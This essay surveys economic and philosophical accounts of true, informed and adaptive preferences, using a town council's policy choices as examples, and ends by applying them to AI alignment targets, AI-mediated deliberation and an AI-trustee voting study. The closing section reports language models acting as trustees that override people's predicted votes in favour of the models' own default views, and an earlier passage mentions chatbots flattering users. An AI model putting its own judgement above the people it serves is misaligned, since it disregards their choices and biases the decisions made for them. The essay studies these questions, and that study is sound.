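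Infante and colleagues argue that if a perfectly rational Joe must have a preference, he would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and we might have no way of finding out which one. They also don't think the inner agent is the slow, reflective thinking that Daniel Kahneman called System 2. In Kahneman's account, System 2 mostly helps when faster, automatic processes run into difficulty. It also evolved later than they did, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

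Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. An economist can identify that error because the prices rank the tariffs objectively. Other inconsistencies lack such a ranking. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from that which valuation is wrong.

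*The econ within or the econ above* defends reconstructing preferences on grounds of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, economists don't need to imagine an inner agent who reasons perfectly.

Bernheim conceded more in 2016, when he called "true preferences" a fiction and suggested that people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights may vary with the situation. He also criticised other economists for defining mistakes circularly, because they identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences and infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

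Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only when the person misunderstood how her options lead to outcomes. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box because she remembers it as full of bananas, but it contains pears, and the red box beside it contains apples. An observer can recognise her mistake by looking in the boxes and seeing what she picks when they are open. The observer doesn't need to assume that she has consistent preferences about everything else.

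Where choices still conflict after the government has removed such mistakes, Bernheim would report a range of values. If a person accepts various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. If the bus lane were worth that much to every resident, the council could build it at a cost of $2 each and reject it at $6. At $4 each, the council could not tell whether the lane was worth its cost.

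Robert Sugden has since argued for judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) responds to Sugden's criticisms and identifies some limitations of his alternative. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticisms.

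Bernheim's definition works well for the resident who thinks the bus is late half the time. The council can show her the records, and if she understands them and still drives, it has no grounds for calling her mistaken. The case of the resident with the form is harder. If she didn't notice that she could change the ticked box, she misunderstood her options, and the council can disregard her choice. But if she read the whole form and was happy to accept whichever option was ticked, she made no mistake, and there is no preference between the pass and the permit for the council to discover.

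## What makes a preference authentic

A woman in the town has looked after her mother for ten years. She says in the council's survey that she doesn't want paid work, but none is open to her, because local employers want people for full days and nobody else can sit with her mother. The council is considering a scheme that would offer carers ten hours of office work a week and pay someone to stay with their relatives while they work. If the council takes her answer at face value, it will conclude that the scheme is worth nothing to her. It can't check her answer against her behaviour, because she has no job offers to accept or refuse.

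Philosophers disagree about what would make a person's stated preference doubtful. Some look at what she knows, others at whether she approves of having the preference, and others at how she came to have it.

### What she would want if she knew more

The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person's own wants are the only final test of what is good for her, but that it is absurd to take her unreasonable wants as seriously as her reasonable ones. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he tried to reconcile these views by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the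 state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted society to satisfy people's true preferences, except hostile ones, such as those arising from sadism or envy.

The carer may believe that she would lose her benefits if she earned anything, when she could earn $200 a week. If she would take the job once she learned this, her true preference is for the job. But if she already has her facts right, Harsanyi's definition gives the council little reason to doubt her. Despair might count as a poor state of mind for choosing, but the definition gives no way to tell a calm person from one who has given up.

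Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, was more specific about how she should consider the facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly while nobody praises or blames her. The carer might spend some weeks imagining the walk to the office, her first payslip and her mother at home with a stranger. If her reluctance faded, it would count as irrational. Brandt accepted the awkward consequence that a desire can pass this test simply because it formed too early for any amount of reflection to change it.

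A fully informed person wouldn't want a bus timetable, since she would already know it, but her uninformed self may badly need one. To address this problem, Peter Railton proposed in 1986 asking what a person's fully informed self would want her to want, given her actual situation. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal adviser.

The adviser's answer depends on which situation the council describes. In the town as it is, wanting a job would only make the carer unhappy, so her adviser might be glad that she doesn't want one. If the council can create the job, the same adviser might want her to take it. A government that asks only what is best for people in their present circumstances could treat its own past decisions as if they couldn't be changed.

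### Whether she approves of her own want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as stay at home. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt's example was a drug addict who also wants to stop, and who wants the desire to stop to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug anyway, the craving that moves him isn't fully his own. If another addict is just as dependent but happy to be, the craving is his own.

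If the carer avoids work because strangers frighten her, and she wishes her choice didn't depend on that fear, Frankfurt's account gives the council a reason to doubt her answer even though she has every fact right. But if she is glad that she doesn't want to work, because she thinks a good daughter would feel the same, then on his account the preference is her own, even though the town has offered her nothing else.

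But her idea of a good daughter could be as foreign to her as the fear, perhaps because her mother drummed it into her. If a first-order desire needs approval from a second-order one, the second seems to need approval from a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's 1975 reply that stopping there is arbitrary, and Frankfurt's later admission that his account had been "terribly obscure".

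Frankfurt then compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same total twice can reasonably stop, because she has no reason to think a third attempt would change it. In later work he required only that a person be satisfied with her desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's answers end the regress but argues that they don't adequately explain what makes someone a person. The book chapter *Frankfurt* is more favourable and suggests that the later view may offer an attractive ideal of autonomy.

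The later view is a poor guide in the carer's case, however, because someone who has given up hope may also have no interest in changing what she wants. If she objects to her own reluctance, the council has good evidence that it shouldn't simply defer to that reluctance, but it learns much less if she doesn't object.

### How she came to want it

When her mother first fell ill, the carer wanted to go on working part-time as a bookkeeper, but the only firm that offered short hours closed. She applied elsewhere for a year and then stopped minding that she had no job. She now says that office life was never for her.

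The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences. His essay in Sen and Williams' collection takes its title, "Sour grapes", from the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy wants that a lack of options has already shaped. In their introduction, Sen and Williams add that someone living under severe oppression may lack the courage to want freedom, or may have seen too little of it to think of wanting it.

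Elster distinguished adaptation from similar changes of mind. The carer may have learned, for instance, that she loves looking after people. A want that adapted to the lack of jobs would tend to revert if the jobs came back, whereas something she had learned usually wouldn't. She may also have seen that she couldn't have what she wanted and deliberately trained herself to value what she had. Elster thought this could be autonomous because she would be shaping her own character, while adaptation happens without a person's awareness. He suggested that people who adapt usually belittle what they can't have, and that people who plan their characters try to see more good in what they have. So the council should worry more if she says office work is pointless than if she says she has come to treasure the afternoons with her mother.

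He proposed two tests. The simpler is whether she knows she is free to do otherwise. If she could take a job and still wanted to stay at home, a lack of jobs couldn't be the reason. The other test compares her wants under two sets of options. Write $x\,P_1\,y$ if she strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ when she faces the first set, and use $P_2$ for the second. Her preferences are autonomous only if there are no options $x$ and $y$ for which

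$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

When one of two options becomes unavailable, a person with authentic preferences may become indifferent between them, but she shouldn't reverse her ranking. A carer who preferred part-time bookkeeping to full-time care when both were possible, but prefers full-time care now that bookkeeping isn't, fails this test.

Elster offered this condition tentatively, and it has at least two weaknesses in practice. A council seldom knows what people wanted ten years ago. A ranking can also reverse for a good reason that happens to arise at the same time. If the carer's mother became much more ill in the year the firm closed, the illness may be why the carer changed her mind.

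Freeing people from adaptation can make them less happy. Suppose the town's carers rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10 while there are no jobs. The council creates a few posts, many more carers start to want one, and the average falls to 6. Anyone who only added up satisfaction would conclude that the council should have left them alone. Elster discussed the Industrial Revolution as such a case and rejected that conclusion. He argued that autonomy must sometimes count for more than satisfaction, since otherwise we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

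In a 1991 paper, John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. She must also be able to reflect on that development without self-deception or anything else that stops her from thinking about herself. If the carer were told about the firm and the applications, she might say, "I should have kept looking," or she might say, "I'm glad I stopped." Only the first answer would count against her present want. But if she was brought up never to complain, she might not complain about this either, so the council would need some evidence beyond her own word that she could think about it freely.

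### Deprivation and respect

Martha Nussbaum doubted that governments should rely so heavily on preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as an injustice. Nussbaum didn't think their earlier contentment justified leaving them without water. She held that a government should guarantee certain central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be things that matter in any human life, including the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others.

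A council that followed Nussbaum could fund the scheme without deciding whether the carer's want was authentic, and the carer could still turn the job down. But the council would be acting partly as a trustee, because it would be relying on a view of what people need. Relying on such a view is easier to defend when the council only adds an option, though the money has to come from something else that residents may want more.

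Serene Khader agreed that some preferences call for outside judgement, but she warned against treating deprived people as incapable of judging for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defined the troubling preferences as those that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that were also bad for it, and that the person would probably give up if conditions improved and she could think it over. Such a person may still reason well and respect herself. The carer might say that she doesn't want work because her brothers pay the rent on condition that she stays at home, and this could be the best bargain available to her.

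Though Khader's warning doesn't refute Elster, since competent people can also persuade themselves that what they can't have isn't worth wanting, it limits what officials may do when they judge a preference to be adaptive. They can take that judgment as a reason to offer the carer more options and discuss them with her, but not as permission to ignore her. Khader also requires them to say exactly what is bad for her. Looking after a parent is a worthwhile way to live, so the council has more reason to worry about her poverty or isolation than about her lack of a job.

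### One survey answer, three explanations

The council's survey records the same answer whatever lies behind it. This table shows whether the want would be the carer's own according to Harsanyi, Frankfurt and Elster:

| Why she says she wants no paid work | Harsanyi | Frankfurt | Elster |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrongly thinks she would lose her benefits | No | Yes, if she approves of the want | Yes |
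| She has always been afraid of strangers, and wishes she weren't | Yes, unless fear stops her thinking clearly | No | Yes |
| She stopped wanting work when the jobs disappeared, and is glad she did | Yes | Yes | No |

So an AI system that corrects only for missing information will leave a resigned person's wants as they are.

The disagreement matters less if the council can make a real offer. If the carer knows the benefit rules, has a job open to her, turns it down and is happy with her decision, Harsanyi, Frankfurt and Elster would all have much less reason to doubt her preference. But the council can't make such an offer for every policy, and it would have to pay for this one before knowing whether anybody wanted it.

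### Wanting at a distance

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal, a goal for an AI far more intelligent than people. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He then extended the idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, if they were more like the people they wished to be, and if they "had grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed.

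This combines several of the ideas above. Fred's box is a case of missing information. The wish to be a better person resembles Frankfurt's second-order desires, and Yudkowsky also wanted people's own views to determine which of their desires the AI should include. Growing up together adds the influence of other people, which a private interview lacks. The carer might think differently after a year among carers who had jobs.

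Yudkowsky described three ways in which an extrapolation can become less trustworthy:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If the carer would take the job as soon as she heard about the benefit rules, the distance is short. If she would need a year of new experiences and arguments first, it is longer. At the far end, the result would make no sense to her at all.
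- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. She might end up wanting the job or not, depending on whom she happened to meet.
- Muddle is inconsistency. She might want a job whenever she was at home and want to be at home whenever she was at work.

When the AI could not predict how people's wishes would develop, he wanted it to leave their options open and wait for them to decide. He also wanted it to require much stronger evidence for pushing people towards something than for warning them away from something they would regret. A wide spread in the predicted wishes would give a council reason to run a trial of the scheme, which it could extend or stop, rather than make a permanent decision either way.

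He was much stricter about people than about the AI he imagined. He wrote that one person helping another shouldn't go beyond what the other would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. Isaiah Berlin had warned of a similar claim, made by rulers who coerce people in the name of those people's true selves.

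Today's AI systems aren't the vastly superior intelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, and officials choose how to use them, so his rule for people is the safer one for a government. He also presented the whole proposal as unfinished and said he might abandon it within a year.

### Can an informed self speak for her?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no fully informed self could compare all the lives a person might lead. Descriptions may not be enough to show someone what a life is like, but if she experiences the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. A carer who has worked in a busy office, for example, can't find out what it is like to spend a life at home without ever missing office work. Sobel considered wiping the person's memory between lives and restoring all her memories at the end, but he doubted that someone who suddenly remembered every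 life would be a reliable judge.

Connie Rosati made the related point in 1995 that what a person makes of a fact depends on her temperament and what she already cares about. The carer's informed self may be unable to appreciate some of the lives she is supposed to compare if she keeps the carer's present character. If she gains a new character that can appreciate them, it is unclear why the carer should listen to her. Elster had similarly written that people who grew up spending alternate years in the city and the countryside would make a better-informed choice between them but would have "less character".

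These objections seriously weaken the idea of one informed self who knows everything and ranks every life, but they weaken the case for ordinary correction much less. The council needs to know whether the carer would like ten hours of work a week, which she can probably judge after learning the benefit rules, talking to someone in a similar job and trying it for a month. It doesn't need to know how she would rank all possible lives. Harsanyi's word "all" requires more information than any government needs or could provide.

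Even a single informed self might be too different from the carer to speak for her. Sobel suggested that a vastly better-informed self might regard her actual life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and might decide that it wasn't worth living. Railton can reply that the informed self, as her adviser, must consider what would be good for her as she is, including her limitations. The two then needn't share tastes, but this doesn't guarantee that the adviser will care about her, so Railton would have to add that condition.

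A more practical test for the council is how much the carer would have to change before she held the preference. If she accepts an explanation within ten minutes, she is still recognisably the same person. If she would need other values, friends and memories, officials are predicting the wishes of somebody she might become. Those wishes may deserve some weight, particularly as a warning, but officials shouldn't count them as what she wants now.

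### Preferences that the question creates

All of these accounts could fail if there is no settled want to find. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with almost the same average winnings:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

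Students who chose a safe bet over a long shot often put a higher price on the long shot when asked how much each bet was worth to them. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among people gambling with real money in a Las Vegas casino. They proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

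Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking affects what they construct. If the council asks the carer to choose between the job and staying at home, she may think of her mother and choose home. She may instead think about money, and say $150, if the council asks what weekly wage would make the job worthwhile. If the job pays $180, the second answer implies that she prefers the job, which contradicts the first, though both are sincere.

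She may still have preferences. The bets were unfamiliar and nearly equal in value, but the wording of a question would hardly change her mind about leaving her mother alone all day. For some choices, though, Harsanyi's ideal conditions may uncover no true preference, just as perfect reasoning might not settle Joe's choice between cake and fruit. The conditions can still help people make up their minds well. Frankfurt's account handles constructed preferences better, because a person can make a want her own by deciding to endorse it, even if she formed it a minute ago.

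### Six possible targets for AI

Designers of AI systems face the same choice when they decide what a system should follow. The philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). For example, if the carer has told her AI assistant not to send her any job adverts, each target could lead it to do something different when the council announces its scheme:

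| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her exact words | Hide the announcement |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant, which was full-time jobs | Show her the announcement |
| Revealed preferences | Her years without applying for a job | Assume she isn't interested |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Explain the benefit rules and suggest applying |
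| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Urge her to apply if isolation is harming her health |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Make sure she has a fair chance to apply, and leave the choice to her |

Gabriel found problems with aligning AI to instructions, intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences. Instructions can be taken too literally, as King Midas's wish was, and intentions can be mistaken or cruel. People's choices give little evidence of what they would want in emergencies and other rare situations, and people may want things that harm themselves or restrict others. Gabriel also cited Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. He thought that informed preferences might come closer to what people authentically want, but that finding them requires a "corrective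 lens", so the designer can no longer claim simply to be observing people. Even a rational, informed person can want to do harm.

Gabriel favoured values, partly because they can combine a person's own direction with limits such as rights. For example, an assistant could follow a carer's wishes unless doing so would hurt somebody else. To decide which values to use and who should choose them, he proposed looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, and he discussed human rights as one candidate.

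Gabriel's list includes informed preferences, but nothing on it depends on whether people approve of their own wants or how those wants developed. Gabriel raises adaptation only as an objection to revealed preferences, but it applies to informed preferences too, since the resigned carer may already know all the facts. A designer who takes adaptation seriously has to turn to other items on the list, such as the carer's interests or her society's values, or else ask Christman's question about how the carer's want developed.

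Later work has largely accepted Gabriel's criticisms. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) repeats that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and criticizes researchers for concentrating on serving a single user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, because someone may click on a link without benefiting from it. *Position* (2024), a paper about how people and AI systems adapt to each other, follows him in making human values its main goal.

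An engineer can take a side in this philosophical debate by choosing a training method, perhaps without noticing. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function could represent any of the six targets with small changes, and which one it represents depends on how the system learns it. A system that infers rewards directly from behaviour follows revealed preferences. If its designers first try to remove the effects of people's biases, it arguably follows informed preferences.

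Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that most widely used AI systems still rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values. Li discusses a proposal by Edelman and colleagues to record "thick" values, which include some justification for holding them. A bare preference could be the product of manipulation, addiction or unequal power, and nothing in the record would show it. The carer's "no paid work" is thin in this sense. If the council recorded the much thicker "I don't want work, because my brothers would stop paying the rent", it would know that a rent subsidy might change her answer.

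People have to spend time giving such reasons. Li supports involving disadvantaged groups in deciding what AI systems should follow, but warns that this puts the burden on them to work out and communicate their values. If the council holds an evening workshop for carers, for example, it will miss those who can't leave the house.

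## Estimating what people would want after reflection

The council has three ways to estimate residents' informed preferences. It can use statistics to compare well-informed residents with similar people who know less. It can inform a few hundred residents and ask them again. Or it can have an AI system judge what would be best for each resident in the long run, though she might not want that even if she were fully informed.

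### Imputing informed opinion

American political scientists developed the statistical method in the 1990s. A researcher starts with a survey that records people's opinions, backgrounds and political knowledge. She fits a model of how opinion varies with knowledge among people of the same background, then predicts what everyone would say if they knew as much as the best informed. The result is called imputed opinion because imputation is the statistical term for filling in unobserved values.

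Suppose the council is also considering a night bus, which would slightly raise local taxes. Half the residents rent their homes and half own them:

| | Share who are informed | Support among the informed | Support among the rest | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Owners | 60% | 50% | 30% | 42% |

Actual support is 44%, halfway between 46% and 42%. To estimate informed support, the council assumes that every renter would think like the informed renters and every owner like the informed owners. Support is then 60%, halfway between 70% and 50%, so the night bus wins.

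In general, let $w_g$ be a group's share of the population and $k_g$ the share of that group who are informed. Let $I_g$ be support among its informed members and $N_g$ support among the others. Then

$$\text{actual} = \sum_g w_g\left[k_g I_g + (1-k_g)N_g\right] \qquad \text{imputed} = \sum_g w_g I_g$$

In the example, imputation restores renters to half of the total. Counting only informed people's answers would instead give 55%, because owners make up three-quarters of the informed.

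Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed votes*, applied the method to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. Voters' chances of supporting a candidate differed by an average of about 10 percentage points from those imputed for fully informed voters. These differences only partly cancelled out across the electorate, so incumbents did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have if everyone had been fully informed. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels wrote that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed voting and tossing a coin.

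Scott Althaus used imputation on policy questions in American surveys from 1988 and 1992. He found that ignorance made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. A government therefore can't correct for ignorance by leaning in one political direction.

### Why the informed may be different

The people who know about the night bus may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey didn't record. Perhaps the informed renters looked up the plan because they work late, and would want the bus even if they knew nothing about its cost, while the other renters are home by seven, and only 40% of them would support it however much they learned about the plan. If the same is true of owners, fully informed support is 44%, as the survey found, and the whole 16-point gain comes from mistaking an interest in night buses for an effect of knowledge, an error statisticians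 call confounding.

The council could add working hours to the list of background traits, but it can't be sure it has thought of every trait that matters. A later reanalysis of American election surveys from 1992 to 2008 shows how easily the method can mislead. Researchers had found that their models fitted the data better when they included political knowledge, and took this as a sign of information effects. But replacing knowledge with the number of adults in a person's household, which is unlikely to make anyone a more informed voter, also improved the fit significantly in three of the five elections.

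An experiment avoids the problem, because chance decides who receives the information. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined surveys with experiments of this kind. He found that facts about particular policies, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid, significantly influenced people's political judgements. But James Kuklinski and colleagues found in 2000 that simply giving people correct facts about welfare did little to change their views on it.

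Gilens also found that tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect of these specific facts. A resident may know the name of every minister but not what the night bus would cost. If the council sorts residents by a general quiz, its "fully informed" group may include many people who know little about the night bus.

### Government by simulated oracle

Some philosophers want governments to act on imputed opinion. Jason Brennan, for example, defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. In a newspaper essay, Brennan (2016) described a version called the "simulated oracle". All citizens could vote and say which policies they support, but they would also take a test of basic political knowledge and disclose their demographic details. Statisticians would then estimate what a public with the same demographic make-up would support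 if it were better informed, and the government could do that instead of what the majority had voted for.

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij developed a similar proposal, called "modelled democracy", from Althaus's work. He argues that Brennan is wrong to classify it as epistocracy, because everyone still votes and a statistical model then filters the result. This is milder than taking the vote from people who fail a test. If only residents who passed could vote about the night bus, owners would outnumber renters three to one.

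But the formula for imputed support leaves out $N_g$, the answers of people who aren't informed. Out of 100 residents, 10 are informed renters, and their answers determine the result for all 50 renters. The other 40 could all change their minds without changing the estimate. Researchers usually fit smoother models to many traits at once. In those models, less informed people have some influence, but mainly on how far the model projects other people's views. These 40 renters therefore seem to have very little power, even though they formally have a vote.

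The test also gives people a reason to cheat. Suppose a campaign for the night bus teaches the answers to ten renters who already support it. Now 20 renters count as informed and 17 of them support the bus, so imputed support among renters rises from 70% to 85%. The town's total rises from 60% to 67.5%, although nobody has changed their mind about the bus. Whoever writes the test can shift the result in a similar way. Brennan suggests questions such as which party controls Congress or what the unemployment rate is, but Gilens's results suggest that these would often fail to test the knowledge that matters to a particular policy.

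Even if the estimate were correct, people could still dispute whether it gave a government the right to overrule a vote. A government could avoid most of these difficulties by using imputation more modestly, to find out where voters need more information. If it shows a 16-point gap between actual and informed support for the night bus, the council has a good reason to explain the plan properly before asking anyone to decide.

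### Informing people and asking again

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, proposed a more direct method in 1988. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to meet, usually for a weekend. They send them briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions and put them to panels of experts and politicians from different sides. At the end they answer the original survey again, in private. They don't have to reach agreement on the proposals, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.

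The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, when about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls on where their power should come from. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies then invested in wind power, so this is one of the clearest cases in which an estimate of informed opinion affected policy.

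Partisans can change their views a lot too. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters met near Dallas for an event called America in One Room. One proposal would have made undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before they could apply to live and work in the United States. Republican support for it fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every child a government bond at birth fell from 62% to 21%. The researchers put the same questions to a control group that didn't attend, to separate the effects of the weekend from those of the news.

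Comparison with the control group can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Participants read a briefing, met people unlike themselves, heard experts answer questions and knew that researchers were watching. Someone who moved towards the centre may have learned something or found it awkward to argue for deportation across a table from an immigrant. Fishkin would probably count that meeting as part of what makes an opinion considered, but a council that wants only to correct factual errors might disagree.

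The organisers also influence the result by choosing what to explain. A briefing on the bus lane might describe the timetable in detail but leave out the disabled residents who park near the clinic. Participants would then know more about one side of the question than the other. Fishkin usually guards against this by having an advisory committee with members from opposing sides approve the materials. This works best when the affected groups have an organisation that can send someone.

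Cost is also a limit. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI and democratic deliberation by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, notes that even well-funded polls can include only a few hundred people, because they require trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments. It reports that participants learn a good deal about policy and tend to move to more moderate positions. But if 300 residents come to favour the night bus and the rest of the town doesn't know why, the council may have a good estimate of informed opinion and an angry public.

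### An AI mediator

AI could make deliberation cheaper. The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion among free and equal people.

Groups of about five people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person wrote a short opinion. A language model generated many candidate statements of what the group had in common. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, based on that member's opinion, and the system combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election. The members then ranked the top statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system produced revised statements, and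 the members voted again. The process took around 15 minutes.

The researchers compared these statements with ones written by people acting as mediators. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process than before it. The team got similar results in a demographically representative British sample. But 56% is a modest preference, and the human mediators were not professionals, so the study doesn't show that the system would outperform an experienced mediator.

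Most of the system's success came from the simulated election, not from the quality of the writing. The system therefore depends on a preference model and shares the weaknesses of other such models. If the model predicts graduates' rankings more accurately than other people's, the system will choose statements that suit graduates, and participants can only choose among those statements in the final vote. The designers suggested showing people the predictions so that they can correct them. On average, the early statements gave majorities and minorities weight in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

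For a council that wants informed preferences, the experiment's main limit is that participants received no expert information. They learned the machine's summary of what others in their group thought, but if everyone had started with the wrong bus timetable, nothing in the process would have corrected it. The members also approved a statement they could all accept, rather than saying what each would choose after reflection. The residents might all endorse "the town needs better transport at night" and still split evenly on the night bus.

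Members also never spoke to each other. This removed some of the social pressure, since a supporter of the bus lane could write to the machine without facing the shopkeepers, but it also gave members no chance to build trust. A resident might accept losing her parking space more readily after meeting someone who needs the bus, and a machine-written summary is unlikely to have the same effect.

A human mediator would struggle to combine a thousand opinions. Some of the system's designers have suggested dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in clusters of ten tables and finally across all the clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level, which would make errors easier to trace. But one resident at each table might need a parking space near the clinic. If every table's statement omits that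 need because the other nine members don't share it, nobody looking at the later statements will know that 100 people do. The extra weight that the revised statements gave to minorities might prevent this, but the designers said the scheme still needed testing.

Other systems leave more of the discussion to people. On Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, software moderates the discussions, and participants have rated them about as highly as discussions with human moderators on several measures of quality. In early 2025, the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI to summarise an online consultation in which nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas and voted on each other's. Voting on short statements takes much less effort than a weekend of discussion, so the city learned more about what residents already wanted than about what they would want on reflection.

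Enríquez and colleagues think AI should help people deliberate without drawing conclusions for them. They want it to prompt people to reflect, summarise large numbers of contributions and keep discussions civil. Each of these takes little extra effort as more people take part. They don't want it to speed up the thinking itself, because people change their minds by working through other people's reasons. They also warn against judging such systems by how much users like them, since people may prefer flattery to a good objection. A chatbot that explained the night bus to each resident could flatter people in this way, telling drivers what they wanted to hear about tax and late workers what they wanted to hear about buses. Residents would become more confident, and the council might wrongly conclude that they were informed.

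### An AI trustee

An AI system could also skip the discussion and act as a trustee in Burke's sense, judging for itself what would serve each resident best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares such a system's votes with those of a delegate that only predicts people's votes.

The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters with varied incomes, regions and politics. Four models then voted on behalf of each voter on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Every proposal was worded in two opposite ways. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for that person at different times, and a formula turned the scores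 into a vote. The researchers also asked each model for its default view, with no voter in the prompt.

Margaret is an imaginary Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. When GPT-4o acted as her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 for her in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so it voted in favour.

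The trustee votes moved towards the models' own views on contested issues. This table shows the percentage of votes that matched a model's default:

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted towards the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Opposition to reducing immigration also rose, from about 70% to 88%, so the shift doesn't come only from a tendency to say yes. The defaults were mostly liberal, and most of the change was in Republicans' votes. Only 19% of their delegate votes on contested issues matched the model's default, compared with 62% of their trustee votes. Democrats' agreement with the default fell from 92% to 86%. The shift was also much larger for people earning under $50,000 than for people earning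 over $100,000.

Where experts agreed on an issue, trustee votes generally moved towards their view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because a trustee makes better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on open questions.

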